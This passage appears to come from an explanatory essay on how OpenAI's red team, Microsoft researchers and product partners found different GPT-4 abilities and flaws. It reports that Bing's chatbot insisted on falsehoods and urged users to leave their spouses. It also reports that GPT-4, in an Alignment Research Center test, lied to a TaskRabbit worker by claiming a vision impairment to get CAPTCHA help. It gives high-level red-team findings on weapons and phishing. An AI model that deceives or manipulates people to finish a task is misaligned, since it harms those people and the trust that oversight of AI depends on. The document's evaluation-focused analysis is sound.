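Researchers at Microsoft also had GPT-4 before its release. The best-known result is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published eight days after the launch. They used an early version that took only text, and mostly tested it on tasks they had made up, which were unlikely to be in its training data. In one, they asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, and the result was crude but recognisable. They also found it was poor at tasks that required planning ahead.

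Bubeck's team conceded that this approach was subjective and informal. They reported few standard scores, but one was 82% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with OpenAI's 67%. The difference could come from the prompts, the version of the model or both. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have underestimated what GPT-4 could do on that test.

Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, were more systematic. They bought two sets of official practice questions, one of 2,173 and one of 376, for the exams that doctors must pass to practise in the United States. The pass mark for these exams is roughly 60%. They used the simplest prompts they could and limited each answer to a single letter.

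| Questions and prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger set, no examples | 83.8% | 49.1% |
| Larger set, five worked examples | 86.7% | 53.6% |
| Smaller set, no examples | 84.3% | 56.9% |
| Smaller set, five worked examples | 86.7% | 58.8% |

(In their introduction, Nori and colleagues describe the 86.7% scores as "zero-shot", meaning without examples, but their tables show otherwise.)

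About one question in seven referred to a picture or graph, which this version of GPT-4 couldn't process. It still got 68% to 80% of those questions right. One described a man who had had heartburn after late or spicy meals for ten years, and referred to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 picked the correct cause from his history alone. When the researchers asked how, it explained that the history was enough.

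The five researchers also had GPT-4 explain its medical reasoning, adapt the explanation to a student and invent variations on a case, much as Khan Academy had been doing with school subjects. Their work is useful confirmation, but it isn't fully independent, because one of them worked at OpenAI, and Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest backer.

Six months later, Microsoft researchers did for images what Bubeck's team had done for text. In *The Dawn of LMMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of GPT-4V on car damage, X-rays, factory defects, IQ puzzles, web pages and much else. To keep the model from relying on memory, they wrote new questions and tried to use pictures that weren't online or that dated from after April 2023.

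Their main new method, which they called visual referring prompting, was to draw on the picture. They circled part of a chart or added an arrow instead of describing which part they meant, and GPT-4V interpreted the marks correctly.

Yang and colleagues were open about choosing their examples. They wanted to show abilities that people might miss "after a few unsuccessful trials", and they warned that some of the complex cases might work only with the specific prompts they had designed. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4V could do these things at least once, but weak evidence that it could do them reliably in everyday use. The partners' success stories have the same weakness, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge it.

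### Bing after fifteen questions

The clearest case of an early product exposing something testers had missed involves a limit rather than an ability. When Microsoft opened its new Bing to the public in February 2023, the chatbot sometimes insisted that false information was true or tried to persuade people to leave their spouses, as Fortune (2023) recalled the following month. Kevin Roose of the New York Times had a disturbing two-hour conversation with it, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails*.

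Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or respond to provocation in a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft suggested this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and tended to reflect the tone of the person asking.

Both are plausible given how the product worked. For each reply, Bing sent the model the new question, Microsoft's standing instructions, search results and the recent conversation. By the twentieth question, that conversation could run to thousands of words, including the model's own replies. If those replies had become emotional, another emotional reply was the most likely continuation, regardless of any instructions to be a helpful search engine.

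Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) says the company began exploring GPT-4 in late summer 2022, did extensive red-teaming with OpenAI, and then put Bing itself through many more rounds before letting the public in. Yet it also says Microsoft learned about the trouble with very long chats "during the preview period". Microsoft responded by limiting their length, at one point to six exchanges per conversation, though it said it meant to raise the limit.

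OpenAI's technical report and system card, published a month after these conversations made the news, don't discuss the problem. The closest they come is a remark that GPT-4 can "double-down on incorrect information" and a footnote about models repeating a user's preferred answer. OpenAI must have known about the problem by then, and it thanks the Bing team in the same report. Perhaps it attributed the behaviour to Bing. Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4 with Microsoft's own instructions and search results, so its outbursts don't prove that the model OpenAI released in March would have behaved the same way.

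People also used the chatbot for entertainment, which Microsoft admitted it "didn't fully envision". Like many of the partners' findings, this one is about users. It also helps explain the other finding, since people chatting for fun are more likely to ask a search engine 15 questions in a row than people looking up a flight.

### What only the red team would look for

The red team found things that no product partner was likely to notice. Its members reported that GPT-4 could suggest vulnerable public targets, criticise a plan for acquiring weapons materials, and point to suppliers that were more likely to break American export rules. It could identify mutations that change how dangerous a pathogen is. It also wrote realistic phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, when it was given background information on a target.

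They also found limits to these abilities. They couldn't get GPT-4 to design new biochemical substances. Many of its answers about weapons were too vague or impractical to use, and longer ones were more likely to contain mistakes. In cybersecurity, it could explain some weaknesses in short programs but was bad at writing code to exploit them.

In a test by the Alignment Research Center, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it shouldn't reveal this and replied that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. A few months later, Be My Eyes was using GPT-4 to help people with vision impairments, but nothing in the company's trial would have led anyone to find out whether the model would lie to a stranger to finish a task.

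Some of these tests also needed a version of GPT-4 with few safeguards. A bank employee who asked the finished product about export controls out of curiosity might have got a refusal and concluded that it didn't know the answer.

### Why they saw different things

Much of the difference comes from what people had been told to look for. OpenAI asked its red team to find harm and its preview customers to find new products, and each group did roughly that. But two groups could also judge the same behaviour differently. When GPT-4 answered the heartburn question without the photograph, it showed good exam technique, and a medical examiner would give it a mark for the correct answer. GPT-4V did something similar when it gave the calories in a drink from a photograph that didn't show them. Only a user who needed to know what was in the picture would care about this, such as a blind person, who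 could have been misled.

Practical differences between users also affected what they found. Sighted researchers discovered that they could circle part of an image, which is hard for a blind tester to do. Blind testers relied on follow-up questions instead, and so learned much more about how the model handled those questions.

Having more users and more time helps most with finding rare behaviour. Suppose a chatbot turns hostile in one of every thousand long conversations. If 50 testers each have ten long conversations, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of them sees it, and whoever does may dismiss it as a fluke. If the public has 100,000 such conversations, it will happen about a hundred times, including to some journalists. Within a week or so, Microsoft was testing Bing with people in more than 169 countries. Khan Academy and Morgan Stanley had fewer users, but they gave the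 model the same kinds of task day after day, which would also reveal errors that a short test could miss.

Skill at prompting affected what each group found. OpenAI left the base model out of its system card's comparisons partly because expert red teamers had found that model hard to use effectively. Nori and colleagues gained two or three percentage points just by adding five examples, and Martínez found that examples with written-out reasoning improved GPT-4's bar exam answers over a basic prompt. The partners had months to make such improvements for their own tasks, while a red teamer with a few dozen hours and a long list of dangers to test had much less opportunity.

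### Uses or capabilities?

A sceptic could say that the partners found new uses for GPT-4, not new capabilities. It could already read pictures, follow instructions and explain things, and the partners brought these abilities to new customers. The system card offers some support for this view. The red teamer who tested GPT-4 on chemistry had it search papers using embeddings, as systems like Morgan Stanley's commonly do. If answering questions about molecules and about retirement accounts in this way is the same capability, the bank didn't discover it.

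In practice, an ability is unknown until someone tries to use it. GPT-4's success at one task was a poor guide to its success at similar ones. It got top marks in AP Biology but got 9 + 5 wrong, and it read Icelandic far better than it wrote it. Nobody could have predicted those failures from the exam scores, and successes aren't necessarily easier to predict. A company deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know how well it does the actual task.

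Taken too far, though, the reply would make every new combination a discovery. A fairer test is whether a careful reader of OpenAI's launch documents would have been confident of the result in advance. That reader would probably have expected GPT-4 to summarise a nightclub's website, since OpenAI had shown it summarising a research paper. They would have been much less sure whether it could make sense of a microwave's buttons in a photograph taken by someone who couldn't see them, because all of OpenAI's examples used clear pictures. By this standard, Stripe mostly found a use for the model, while Be My Eyes learned something about what it could do.
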